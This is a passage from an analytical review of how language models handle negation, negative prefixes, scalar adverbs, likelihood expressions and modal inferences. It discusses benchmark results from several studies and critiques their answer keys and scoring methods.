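| GPT-4 | 13% | 5% | 0% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 92% | 57% | 28% | 14% |
| LLaMA-30B | 100% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

LLaMA-30B answered "yes" when the sports matched and "no" when they differed, whether or not the word in the question had a negative prefix. Its score of 4.9% therefore reflects better reasoning than the 49.5% of LLaMA-7B, which answered "no" to everything. The same effect made larger models do worse on NeQA.

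A strong bias towards "no" explains most of GPT-3.5's answers, 87% of which were "no". The model also ignored the prefix, since it said "yes" only when the sports matched, as it had when the question used "plausible". The proportion of "no" answers alone would not reveal this second fault.

GPT-4 did respond to the prefix. When the sports differed, it never called the sentence plausible, and it called it implausible 39% of the time. Its main difficulty was that it was reluctant to say "yes" about invented sports. When the sports matched, it usually denied both that the sentence was plausible and that it was implausible. This reluctance explains its score of 56.7% in FIC, where the question contained no negation and GPT-4 answered "no" to 93.8% of the items. That answer is defensible, because nothing about turboglide is plausible to somebody who knows the sport does not exist. When the solved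 examples also used invented names, GPT-4 scored 99.8% on a smaller sample of sports and occupations, so it could follow the argument once the examples made clear that invented sports counted.

The FICNEG-O prompt also switches terms. Its opening instruction is to decide whether a sentence is "plausible or not", and all three examples use "plausible", but the last question uses "implausible". A model that judges whether the sentence is plausible, as instructed, will appear unable to read a prefix. The supplied reasoning stops before concluding that a plausible sentence is not implausible, and the model could not add that step because it had only one word left to write.

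Some of the ten word pairs are also poor opposites. "Unbelievable" can mean "amazing", and "uncredible" is rare. GPT-4's accuracy in FICNEG-O had a standard deviation of 15.9 points across the ten pairs, so its result depended heavily on the word. Ye and colleagues give no human score for comparison. FICNEG-O best measures whether a model lets one changed word override an instruction and three examples. Most models of 2023 did not. That failure matters in practice, but it differs from not knowing what "implausible" means.

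### Prefixes and tokens

A model may overlook a prefix because it never receives the prefix as a unit. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits words based on how often strings of letters occur, not what they mean. GPT-4's tokeniser divides "anticlinal" into "antic", "l" and "inal", while BERT's keeps "anti" whole.

In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters, using a list of 2,089 words with a negative prefix or suffix. Even the best tokeniser, T5's, kept the prefix or suffix as a separate token only 75% of the time. They then asked three models whether each word contains negation:

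| Model | Prefix or suffix kept whole | Question only | With explanation and two examples | The same, with a hyphen added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67% | 78.3% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| LLaMA-2-13B (chat version) | 66% | 70.7% | 76.7% | 95.6% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 75% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 94.8% |

Adding a hyphen after the prefix, as in "un-intended", nearly always makes the tokeniser keep the prefix whole, and it raised LLaMA-2's score by 19 points. This gain may not show that tokenisation causes errors, because a hyphen also draws attention to the prefix, as it would for a human reader. The published hyphen scores cover only words that do contain negation, so a model that treated any hyphen as a sign of negation would also score higher. Models can evidently combine awkward fragments into the right word. Without hyphens, the researchers found no significant correlation between how the tokeniser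 divided a word and whether the model judged it correctly. FLAN-T5-XXL also correctly judged 95.8% of words that merely begin or end with the same letters as a negative prefix or suffix, though it got some wrong, such as "unidirectional".

GPT-4's 89.0% understates its knowledge, because the list uses a broad definition of negation. About 40% of its 235 errors, which include errors on words without negation, were on words that reverse an action or direction, such as "detach" and "downstairs", which few people would call negations. About a tenth were mistakes in the list, which wrongly includes "uncle". Only 17%, or some 40 words, were ordinary cases such as "immortal". GPT-4 did much worse on invented words such as "dis-roagly", recognising 43.4% of those with a negative prefix or suffix. Most of these errors involved forms like "re-" and "para-", whose meaning depends on the rest of the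 word, so "no" was often a reasonable answer.

These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 failed on "implausible" because it could not recognise the prefix. In sentiment analysis, which is judging whether a text is positive or negative, the three models relied on negative prefixes more than on "not". Their accuracy on film reviews fell slightly when the researchers replaced words like "uninteresting" with "not interesting". FLAN-T5-XXL and LLaMA-2 also tended to label neutral words as negative if they had a negative prefix or suffix.

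### Newer evidence from small models

Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, sorted the questions in CONDAQA, the test with edited Wikipedia passages, by type of negation. Given no solved examples, Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.4% where the passage contained a negative prefix or suffix, 60.5% with single words like "not", and 67.5% with phrases like "no longer". The gap between the first two is small, and the passages differ in more than the negation, so the prefixes and suffixes may not have caused the lower score. A fairer comparison would change only the form of the negation, as the 2026 benchmark on probability words does with "incorrect" and "not correct".

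Tan and Blanco also trained models to predict, from one sentence, whether the next would contain a negation. They used separate training sets for negation expressed by prefixes and suffixes, by single words, and by phrases. The prefix and suffix set helped most on CONDAQA, raising RoBERTa-large's score from 54.1% to 68.0%, compared with 65.2% for the single-word set. Llama 3.2 3B's score rose only from 58.9% to 59.6%, which is not statistically significant.

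RoBERTa's accuracy on questions about single negative words rose just as much, from 57.2% to 70.7%, so its gain was not specific to prefixes. Variety in the training data may explain part of the advantage. The set with prefixes and suffixes contained 167 different negative forms, whereas "not" alone made up 42% of the single-word set. When Tan and Blanco used six equally common forms of each type, RoBERTa's scores were almost equal, at 66.4% and 66.1%, although Llama 3.2 3B still scored four points higher with prefixes and suffixes than with single words. Their largest model has 3 billion parameters, and no comparable test of prefixes appears to exist for the leading models of 2025 or 2026.

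## Adverbs of degree, frequency and likelihood

"Always" and "never" are opposites, but unlike "plausible" and "implausible" they have a series of words between them. Anyone who knows the order of the series can infer, for example, that a place where it is often cold is sometimes cold. *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (Lorge and Pierrehumbert, 2023) tested whether language models know the order of 24 such scalar adverbs. Nearly all of its evidence comes from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with GPT-3 appearing only in an appendix.

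### Why context gives so few clues

"Always" and "never" fit the same sentences, just as "hot" and "cold" do. The surrounding words also give fewer clues about an adverb than about most nouns, because most nouns belong to particular topics, while adverbs go with any topic.

Lorge and Pierrehumbert explain this by treating adverbs as operators, words that need context to complete their meaning. "Tall" is also an operator, since it means taller than some threshold, and the threshold is different for a child and a tower. "Very" raises that threshold, so its meaning is one step further from anything concrete. The word "not" adds to the difficulty because it can appear wherever a scalar adverb can and is more common than any of them. In the Reddit posts that supplied the test items, "not" occurs 40,986 times, "very" 22,818 times and "frequently" 52 times.

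The 24 adverbs form three scales, here from weakest to strongest:

| Scale | Adverbs |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | maybe / perhaps / possibly (tied), arguably, probably, actually, certainly, definitely |
| Frequency | never, occasionally, sometimes, often, generally, usually, frequently, always |
| Degree | hardly, slightly, basically, pretty, quite, very, really, completely |

One of these adverbs can entail another only if both are on the same scale. If the water is very hot, it is at least slightly hot, but it may not be hot often.

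### Ranking the adverbs from embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers that a model computes for a word in its context. To estimate what "very" contributes, Lorge and Pierrehumbert took the embedding of an adjective in a phrase like "very hot" and subtracted the embedding of the same adjective on its own. They then checked how closely the difference pointed along the line from the bottom word of the scale to the top word:

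score = cos(v_adjective with adverb − v_adjective alone, v_top − v_bottom)

They averaged this over 40 common adjectives. If the embeddings reflect the scale, stronger adverbs should get higher scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of adverb pairs ranked in the right order. The other columns give Spearman rank correlations, which are negative if the order tends to be reversed.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Likelihood | Frequency | Degree |
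|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| BERT-large | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.53 | 0.77 | −0.32 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give a pairwise accuracy of about 0.50. With only eight words on a scale, a random order would give a correlation above 0.74 or below −0.74 about one time in twenty, so the correlations are less impressive than they look. By that standard, the likelihood results are probably real, BERT-large's frequency result is borderline, and the degree results could be chance. The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which for BERT-large implies that roughly three quarters of the pairs were in order. The paper does not explain the difference.

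The results depend as much on the method as on the model. Lorge and Pierrehumbert tried two other methods, borrowed from work on adjectives, and for BERT-base the frequency correlation was −0.28, 0.14 or 0.68 depending on the method. The embeddings contain some information about order, but it is hard to say how much, because changing the method can reverse the sign of the correlation.

### Guessing a hidden adverb

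For the second task, Lorge and Pierrehumbert took 960 items from political Reddit posts from 2015, 40 for each adverb. Each item has up to 40 words of context followed by an adverb and an adjective. The model has to fill in the missing adverb. In "Slavery was not moral but it was ... legal", the original adverb was "certainly". Lorge and Pierrehumbert expected even people to do badly at this.

One measure was how often the model ranked the writer's adverb above "not". RoBERTa did so in 59% of the items, BERT-large in 41%, BERT-base in 27% and GPT-2 in 11%. GPT-2 was at a disadvantage because its input didn't include the adjective after the gap. The earlier text helped RoBERTa, which scored 12% with only "is ... legal" as input. The other measure, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank of the writer's adverb, so an adverb in fifth place contributes 0.2. RoBERTa's average was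 0.22.

BERT's top predictions were "not" and "very", whichever adverb the writer had used. Lorge and Pierrehumbert see a frequency effect here. There surely is one, but it need not be a fault, because "not" is almost 800 times as common as "frequently" in these posts. Even a program that estimated every probability perfectly would usually put "not" first unless the earlier text ruled it out, and often it does not. In one item, a writer facing some 600 pages of reading adds that a lot of it is "really dry". "Not dry" would contradict the writer but still make sense. Lorge and Pierrehumbert therefore call the comparison with "not" indicative only. The task mostly measures how much the earlier text reveals about the adverb, rather than whether a model represents "often" as stronger than "sometimes".

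### Completing an entailment

The third task tests the order directly. It has two conditions:

- **BELOW:** "If it is often cold, then it is at least ... cold." Correct answers are weaker than "often", such as "sometimes".
- **ABOVE:** "If it is ... cold, then it is at least sometimes cold." Correct answers are stronger than "sometimes", such as "often".

The BELOW and ABOVE conditions both depend on the rule that "If it is X cold, then it is at least Y cold" is true when X is at least as strong as Y. In BELOW, the model is given X and must provide Y, while in ABOVE it is given Y and must provide X. Because the rule is the same, a model that has learned the adverbs' order of strength should do equally well on both.

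Lorge and Pierrehumbert built 40,960 sentences from eight templates for each condition and 160 adjectives, including 40 invented ones. They looked at the model's ten most probable words and took the first one on their list of adverbs as its answer. They set aside trivial answers, as in "If it is sometimes cold, then it is at least sometimes cold", and answers from the wrong scale.

"Not" was a frequent answer, and in "If it is not cold, then it is at least sometimes cold" it produces a contradiction. With negations counted as errors, accuracy was 0.35 for BERT-large and 0.42 for RoBERTa. When the scoring skipped "not", "never" and "hardly" and took the next adverb instead, both models scored 0.88. The appendix reports the conditions separately for each group of adjectives, and averaging the groups gives:

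| Condition and scoring | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| BELOW, negations counted | 24% | 37% |
| ABOVE, negations counted | 45% | 48% |
| BELOW, negations skipped | 83% | 82% |
| ABOVE, negations skipped | 93% | 95% |

Even the scores of 45% and 48% are due in large part to grammar. BERT-large scored 1% and RoBERTa 0% on "If it is ... blue, then it is at least quite blue", but they scored 93% and 92% on "If it is at most quite blue, then it is not ... blue". The second template already has a "not" before the gap, so another one hardly fits. Scores were above 80% on all three templates with "not" before the gap, but no higher than 42% on any of the four ABOVE templates with "at least".

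Lorge and Pierrehumbert count every negation as a contradiction, which is slightly too strict. For example, "If it is at most never cold, then it is not often cold" is clumsy but true. However, most of the negative answers were plain "not", so the strict scoring doesn't explain the models' poor results.

### How common words produce a high score

The 0.88 is no better as evidence that the models know the order. Imagine a program that knows which scale an adverb belongs to and nothing else. In the ABOVE condition it always answers "always", "actually" or "very", which are common words and sit high on their scales. The table applies it once to every adverb that has a stronger one above it, leaving out "never" and "hardly", as Lorge and Pierrehumbert did:

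| Scale | Fixed answer | Correct above | Wrong above | Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | always | occasionally, sometimes, often, generally, usually, frequently | | |
| Likelihood | actually | maybe, perhaps, possibly, arguably, probably | certainly | actually |
| Degree | very | slightly, basically, pretty, quite | really | very |

That makes 15 correct answers out of 17, or 88%, without any knowledge of which adverb is stronger. The models scored only a little higher, at 93% and 95%.

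A preference for strong words should lower a model's score in the BELOW condition, but the phrase "at least" makes the model more likely to choose weak words, whatever the premise, because "at least always cold" sounds odd. Lorge and Pierrehumbert think this cue affects the models less than their preference for common words, which would explain why both did worse on BELOW. They conclude from the gap that neither model understands the logic in general.

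The results do rule out one other shortcut, recalling familiar phrases like "very good". Models that relied on it should have done best with common adjectives, but RoBERTa scored 90% with invented adjectives and 70% with common ones in the BELOW condition, with negations skipped. BERT-large gave trivial answers 33% of the time and RoBERTa 25%, compared with 13% for adverbs chosen at random. People would presumably give few trivial answers, though nobody collected human answers to check.

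Training on natural language inference did not help. Lorge and Pierrehumbert turned the items into pairs like "It is always cold. It is sometimes cold" and tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI. The models scored 45% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. MNLI may be poor training data for this kind of item because the crowd workers who labeled it accepted likely inferences as well as strict ones.

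### GPT-3's short appearance

The appendix tests text-davinci-002 on 5,120 sentences from two of the sixteen templates, with a prompt that imitates the fill-in-the-gap format and asks for ten completions. RoBERTa's results on the same sentences are alongside:

| Condition and scoring | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| BELOW, negations counted | 40% | 59% |
| ABOVE, negations counted | 46% | 0% |
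| BELOW, negations skipped | 46% | 73% |
| ABOVE, negations skipped | 80% | 98% |
| Both, negations counted | 43% | 29% |
| Both, negations skipped | 62% | 85% |

GPT-3 scores higher than RoBERTa when negations are counted, because it produced fewer of them, but much lower when they are skipped. The comparison puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage, since Lorge and Pierrehumbert chose this pair of templates because its ABOVE version was RoBERTa's hardest. GPT-3 also gave fewer trivial answers (10% against 18% with negations skipped). Lorge and Pierrehumbert attribute its low score of 62% to an even stronger bias toward common words from the top of the scale. The difference between its ABOVE and BELOW results is consistent with this, because such words are nearly always right in ABOVE and usually wrong in BELOW.

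The format is a further problem because BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill gaps, whereas GPT-3 has to infer from the prompt that a marker stands for a missing word. The scoring takes the first suitable word, which for RoBERTa is the most probable suitable word. For GPT-3 it depends on how the completions were obtained and ordered, and the appendix gives few details about that. A fairer test would compare the probabilities of whole sentences ending in "at least sometimes cold" and "at least always cold", which requires no gap and works for both kinds of model.

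Newer models also favour common answers, including in tasks that don't involve adverbs. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 counted the items in a list much more accurately when the right answer was a common number, such as 100, than when it was a rarer one, such as 83. Accuracy was more closely related to how common the number was than to its size.

### Who decides which word is stronger

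No standard ranking of these adverbs existed, so Lorge and Pierrehumbert made their own from dictionary definitions and the linguistic literature. They list this as a limitation, and some of their choices are disputable. For example, they rank "frequently" above "usually", so they count "If it is frequently cold, then it is at least usually cold" as correct. But a train that is late two days in five is frequently, though not usually, late.

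Other researchers use different orders. Lorge and Pierrehumbert place "really" above "very", but Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, reverse the two. Gao and colleagues also treat "somewhat" as weaker than "slightly", whereas Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, treats it as stronger. These disagreements concern neighbouring words, and nobody would dispute that "always" is stronger than "sometimes". Scoring neighbouring and distant pairs separately would show whether a model's errors fall where people also disagree.

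An alternative is to average many people's ratings, which avoids relying on a few linguists' judgement. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier surveys into a list of 115 expressions of uncertainty, each with a value between 0 and 1 based on 336 ratings on average. "Toss-up" gets 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. But averages can hide a split. When people put a number on "possible", their answers tend to cluster near 0% and near 50%, so the average describes few of them.

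### Stronger and weaker adjectives

No one seems to have directly rerun Lorge and Pierrehumbert's tests on newer models. The closest later work covers adjectives, which form similar scales ("warm", "hot", "scalding"), and a few adverbs of degree.

*Adjective Scale Probe* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2023) tested BERT, DeBERTa and T0 on whether one sentence entails another. All of the models tended to treat "The rod is big" as entailing both "The rod is gigantic" and "The rod is very big". After training on examples like the one with "big" and "gigantic", the models ordered new pairs of adjectives almost perfectly but still failed on "very" in the same yes-or-no format. This closely resembles the negation results, where DeBERTa learned one pattern from MoNLI without extending it to the next.

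Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, used phrases that make sense in only one order. "Good but not awesome" is fine and "awesome but not good" is not, so a model that knows which word is stronger should find the first more probable. On three collections of adjective pairs, the results were:

| Model | 548 pairs | 330 pairs | 61 pairs |
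|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts from Google Books | 31% | 22% | 44% |
| BERT-large | 57% | 56% | 74% |
| Flan-T5-xl | 68% | 62% | 87% |
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | 67% | 74% | 85% |

GPT-4 beat BERT-large on all three word collections, but the much smaller Flan-T5-xl beat GPT-4 on two. These scores understate what the models encode about the strength of words. When Lin and colleagues used BERT-base's embeddings to rank the words in the smallest collection, they ordered 97% of the pairs correctly, although they chose the best layer after seeing the results. The two larger collections also include words of equal strength, so scores on them measure both ranking words and recognising ties.

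Knowing that "huge" is stronger than "big" is of little use to a model that can't reason with it. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, using sentences like "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", which implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. A model might prefer that conclusion from general knowledge, so they measured how much more it preferred the conclusion after "let alone" than after a plain "or". They also included sentences that go against common sense, with "huge" and "tiny" swapped. Of the 36 models tested, several of modest size passed, including some with under 400 million parameters. All the models trained on about as much text as a person meets while growing up failed. Evidently, models can learn the scale and the construction from text alone, but they need a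 lot of it.

### "Slightly", "very" and a plant's height

The study by Gao and colleagues is the closest to a modern test of adverbs. They told 11 models that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asked whether it follows that a plant of some other height is "very tall", "slightly tall" and so on. The heights ran from 60 to 140 cm in steps of 2 cm. For comparison, 40 people answered in English and 80 in Chinese.

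Words that strengthen an adjective gave most models little trouble. Like people, they demanded a taller plant for "extremely tall" than for "tall". Words that weaken it produced a different pattern. People were readiest to call a plant "relatively tall" at around 110 cm and less willing above that. The models grew more willing all the way up. In English, the correlation between GPT-4o's answers and people's was 0.82 to 0.86 for "very", "really" and "extremely", 0.74 for "relatively" and 0.70 for "slightly". (The published values for "somewhat" match those for the plain adjective exactly in all 11 models, which looks like a copying error.)

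Gao and colleagues call this a failure to understand weakening words, but the models' answers are defensible under strict entailment. In Lorge and Pierrehumbert's answer key, anything very cold is also at least slightly cold, so by the same logic a 140 cm plant is at least slightly tall. People reject "slightly tall" for such a plant because "slightly" suggests "and no more than that", which on one view is an implicature. One could reply that the upper limit is part of what "slightly" means, and that Lorge and Pierrehumbert include "at least" to remove it. Either way, the models differ from people, and whether their answers are wrong depends on the answer key.

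The paper contradicts itself on phrases like "not very tall". According to the abstract, models fail to understand them, but according to the results section, models show "a clear understanding". The study had no human answers for these phrases that could resolve the contradiction.

Tabach looked at what happens when a model has to act on such a word. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, received the instruction that architects should spend "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and had to set the share of their time. Ten adverbs gave only five different median answers:

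| Adverb | Median share of time |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | between 50% and 70% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The rank correlation with Tabach's own ordering was 0.845, so the model kept the broad order but lost the finer distinctions. The oddest result is that the model responded to "slightly more" with half of all working time. But the instruction did not include how much time the architects were already spending, and there was no version without an adverb, so 50% may just be the model's default for any request to increase something.

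When the prompt did give the current share, the correlation rose above 0.91 for starting shares up to 10%. It fell to about zero at 75%, where all ten words led to 80%. Some of this drop is sensible, since a large share has less room to increase. At 89%, though, the model acted on "drastically" in 28 of 30 runs and on "dramatically" in only one. Tabach had no human answers for comparison, and people might well treat "slightly" and "marginally" as equivalent too.

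### Putting numbers on likelihood

The likelihood scale has been tested most broadly on recent models, though with adjectives and set phrases instead of adverbs. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale of 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them somewhat higher values, especially "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at 37.

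A model can put the words in the right order and still use them inconsistently. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. A model that answered 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four small models did worse than 25, including GPT-5.4 nano (26.8) and Llama 3 8B (27.7). Within the GPT-5 family, the error grew as the models got smaller.

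This is much better than any result from BERT or GPT-3 on adverbs, but the test is also easier. The prompt explains the scale and names one expression at a time, so the model never has to infer one statement from another, such as "probably" from "certainly". Frequency adverbs have had the least follow-up, and none of these later studies tests whether a model can infer "sometimes" from "often".

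## Inferences with "probably", "might" and "must"

Linguists call "probably", "might" and "must" epistemic modals when they express how sure a speaker is. "Fido might be in the garden" means that nothing the speaker knows rules it out. "Fido must be in the garden" means that what the speaker knows leaves no other possibility. Several teams have tested whether language models, including recent ones, can infer a sentence with one of these words from a sentence with another.

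### GPT-4 and the dog in the garden

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on 20 patterns of inference with "if", "might" and "must". Each pattern had 20 yes/no questions about whether a conclusion follows, plus 20 with invented words ("If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled") to keep models from relying on general knowledge. Experts agree about 11 of the patterns. On those 11, gpt-4-0613 scored 83.5% and the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 89.5%. Guessing would score 50%. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4's score to 88.7%.

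The most revealing result comes from two questions on which experts disagree. Both start from the premise "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden" and ask whether Fido is inside. Only the second premise differs:

- **"It's not the case that Fido must be in the garden."** The GPT-4 models accepted the conclusion.
- **"Fido might not be in the garden."** They rejected it.

The same models agreed that "might not" entails "not must". So if Fido might not be in the garden, then it's not the case that he must be there. GPT-4 had concluded from that second statement that Fido is inside, so it should have accepted the conclusion from both statements or from neither.

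According to Holliday and colleagues, people reject both inferences. If nobody knows where Fido is, it is true that he is either inside or else must be in the garden, and it is not true that he must be in the garden. But he could still be in either place, so it doesn't follow that he is inside. The researchers suggest that models overgeneralise the familiar rule "P or Q; not Q; therefore P". The version with "not ... must" has exactly this form, while the version with "might not" doesn't look like it. The models were still inconsistent when they reasoned before answering. Leading models also often gave inconsistent answers when asked the questions in a single conversation, and how often depended on the order of the questions.

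Models also overgeneralised inferences with "if". Suppose the Lakers have a 60% chance of winning a title, the Warriors 35% and the Celtics 5%. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is likely (65%) that the Warriors won't win. But it isn't likely that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will, because the Celtics' chance in that case is 5 in 40. The models that did best overall all wrongly accepted this kind of conclusion when asked to answer without reasoning first.

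Almost all the models accepted two patterns of inference that experts agree are invalid. One is inferring from "The envelope must have been upstairs or under a bed" that either it must have been upstairs or it must have been under a bed. The other is inferring that an envelope might be both upstairs and under a bed because it might be upstairs and it might be under a bed. These patterns make up about one in eight of the questions whose answers experts agree on, so a model that got only these wrong would score about 87%, close to the top scores.

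Both mistakes are easy to make. A reader could mistake the first conclusion for a wordier version of its premise. The second sounds plausible because most houses have beds upstairs, and it fails only in cases such as a house with all its beds downstairs. Holliday and colleagues took their answer key from published expert judgements and tested no human participants, so it is unclear how many people would make the same mistakes.

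### Later models on related patterns

Holliday and colleagues posted data for OpenAI's o1 reasoning models online, but their paper doesn't discuss the results. Later studies cover simpler relatives of their patterns. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 60 problems for each pattern and varied the wording, for example with "it is certain that" in place of "must". These are the shares of correct answers without solved examples or written reasoning:

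| Inference | Does it follow? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not certain → might not | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| might not → not certain | yes | 97% | 90% | 98% |
| must → might | yes | 92% | 62% | 97% |
| impossible → not certain | yes | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| might → must | no | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show that these models, like GPT-4, nearly always treat "might not" and "not must" as equivalent. They are weakest at inferring "not certain" from "impossible". GPT-4o got this right every time when the content fitted common sense but only 30% of the time when it did not, as with a claim that fire may not need oxygen. The phrase "not certain" also suggests that something is still possible, which makes the conclusion sound wrong after "impossible".

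The same team tested four open reasoning models in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026). All four always rejected the step from "It must be raining or snowing" to "It must be raining". Three models without reasoning training rejected it 63% of the time when they answered immediately and 90% when they reasoned first. The 63% probably understates how well they did, because the scoring gave no credit for the third option, "undetermined", which is a defensible answer here. One of the three models chose that option for up to 95% of the items in some inference patterns.

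Reasoning models did worse where everyday inference differs from textbook logic. Most people would infer "It might be raining" from "It might be raining or snowing", although the inference isn't valid in standard modal logic. The reasoning models accepted it 59% of the time, and the other models at least 97% of the time. Reasoning models also nearly always accepted the inference from "2 + 2 is not 5" to "If 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside", which is valid on the classical reading of "if". The 2024 models had mostly rejected other inferences that depend on this reading. The answer key for everyday inference is again based on the literature rather than a survey of people.

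### A benchmark for "probably"

In July 2026, Hasan, Greff and Grissom added "probably" in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They used 14,320 prompts built from fifteen templates covering ten valid patterns and three invalid ones. They tested 29 models, a different set from Holliday's, ranging from one with 270 million parameters to Claude Opus 4.7. They switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level, so the models answered with little or no reasoning.

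In one valid item, the premise is "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and the question is whether it is true that Savir might be there. "Probably" means a chance of at least 50%, while "might" requires only some chance, so the answer is Yes. In the negated version, the question is whether it is false that Savir might be there, and the answer is No.

An invalid item reverses the direction of the inference. Its premise is "Savir might be at the party", and the question is whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. A 10% chance is enough for "might" but not for "probably", so the conclusion doesn't follow, and the answer in the key is No. For the negated version, "Is it false that ...?", the answer in the key is Yes.

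Hasan and colleagues wanted a score that a model could not raise by favouring one answer. They therefore averaged accuracy separately for each correct answer and took the lower figure, which they call the floor:

accuracy on Yes items = (plain valid + negated invalid) / 2

accuracy on No items = (negated valid + plain invalid) / 2

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses has a floor of about 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 0.5. The last column here is the lower of the two plain scores, which leaves out negated questions:

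| Model | Plain valid (Yes) | Negated valid (No) | Plain invalid (No) | Negated invalid (Yes) | Floor | Floor, plain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.994 | 0.636 | 0.648 | 0.491 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.892 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.248 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.671 | 0.710 | 0.887 | 0.239 | 0.455 | 0.671 |
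| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.997 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.878 | 0.095 | 0.030 |

Qwen3 0.6B answered Yes to almost everything, including 97% of the plain invalid items, and the floor shows this clearly. For Opus 4.7, the floor is the average of 0.892 and 0.248, so its low value comes almost entirely from the negated invalid items.

### Questions that invite agreement

Each question in the benchmark has five wordings. The wording made little difference on plain questions, where average accuracy across the models was between 67.6% and 71.4%. It mattered much more on negated questions, where accuracy was between 48.8% and 58.4% for four of the wordings but 29.2% for "Does it not follow that ...?" In a separate comparison, the models scored 52.3% on negated questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid".

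Hasan and colleagues suggest that the "not" versions confuse the models because they are ambiguous. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" usually means "Isn't it correct ...?" and invites a Yes. A confused model should score about 50%, however, and the strongest models scored far lower. Since they almost always answered Yes or No, every error is a correct answer to the "Isn't it ...?" reading:

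| Model | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid" | The latter, rescored as "Isn't it ...?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

The gap disappears for the two Claude models and the smaller Gemma when the answer key uses the usual meaning of the question. Gemma 4 31B seems to have mixed the two readings.

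The models' average of 56.5% on "Is it not probable that ...?" counts against this explanation, because that question can also invite agreement. Perhaps "not probable" is easier to read as "improbable", whereas "Is it not correct that ...?" is a standard way of seeking agreement. Answers from people would help to settle this, but the study collected none.

### When the premise leaves the question open

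The answer key has a separate problem with negated invalid items. If we know only that Savir might come, the chance could be 10% or 90%. No is a reasonable answer to "Is it true that Savir will probably come?", in the sense that the premise doesn't establish the claim. But the premise doesn't establish that the claim is false either, so by the same standard the answer to "Is it false that Savir will probably come?" should also be No, whereas the key gives Yes.

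The same applies to "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not probable that ...?". By contrast, "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?" is about the inference itself, and the correct answer is Yes.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a reasoner who makes no mistakes but answers No when the premise leaves a matter open, and who takes "Does it not follow ...?" to mean "Doesn't it follow ...?". Eleven of the fifteen templates are valid. On "true/false" questions, this reasoner would get all the plain items and 11/15 of the negated ones, which averages about 87%. The same method gives the other scores:

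| Wording of the question | Imaginary reasoner | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true / false that ...? | 87% | 85% |
| Is it correct / incorrect that ...? | 87% | 87% |
| Is it valid / invalid to conclude that ...? | 100% | 100% |
| Does it follow / not follow that ...? | 50% | 50% |
| Is it probable / not probable that ...? | 87% | 88% |

Gemma's scores match the imaginary reasoner's very closely, and its 100% score shows that it handled both the modals and the negation when the question was clear. On negated invalid items, however, the imaginary reasoner would score 0.20 and Gemma scored 0.372, so Gemma sometimes answered Yes where the premise didn't settle the answer. Some of those may be items that go from "probably" to "certain", where "probably" itself suggests a lack of certainty.

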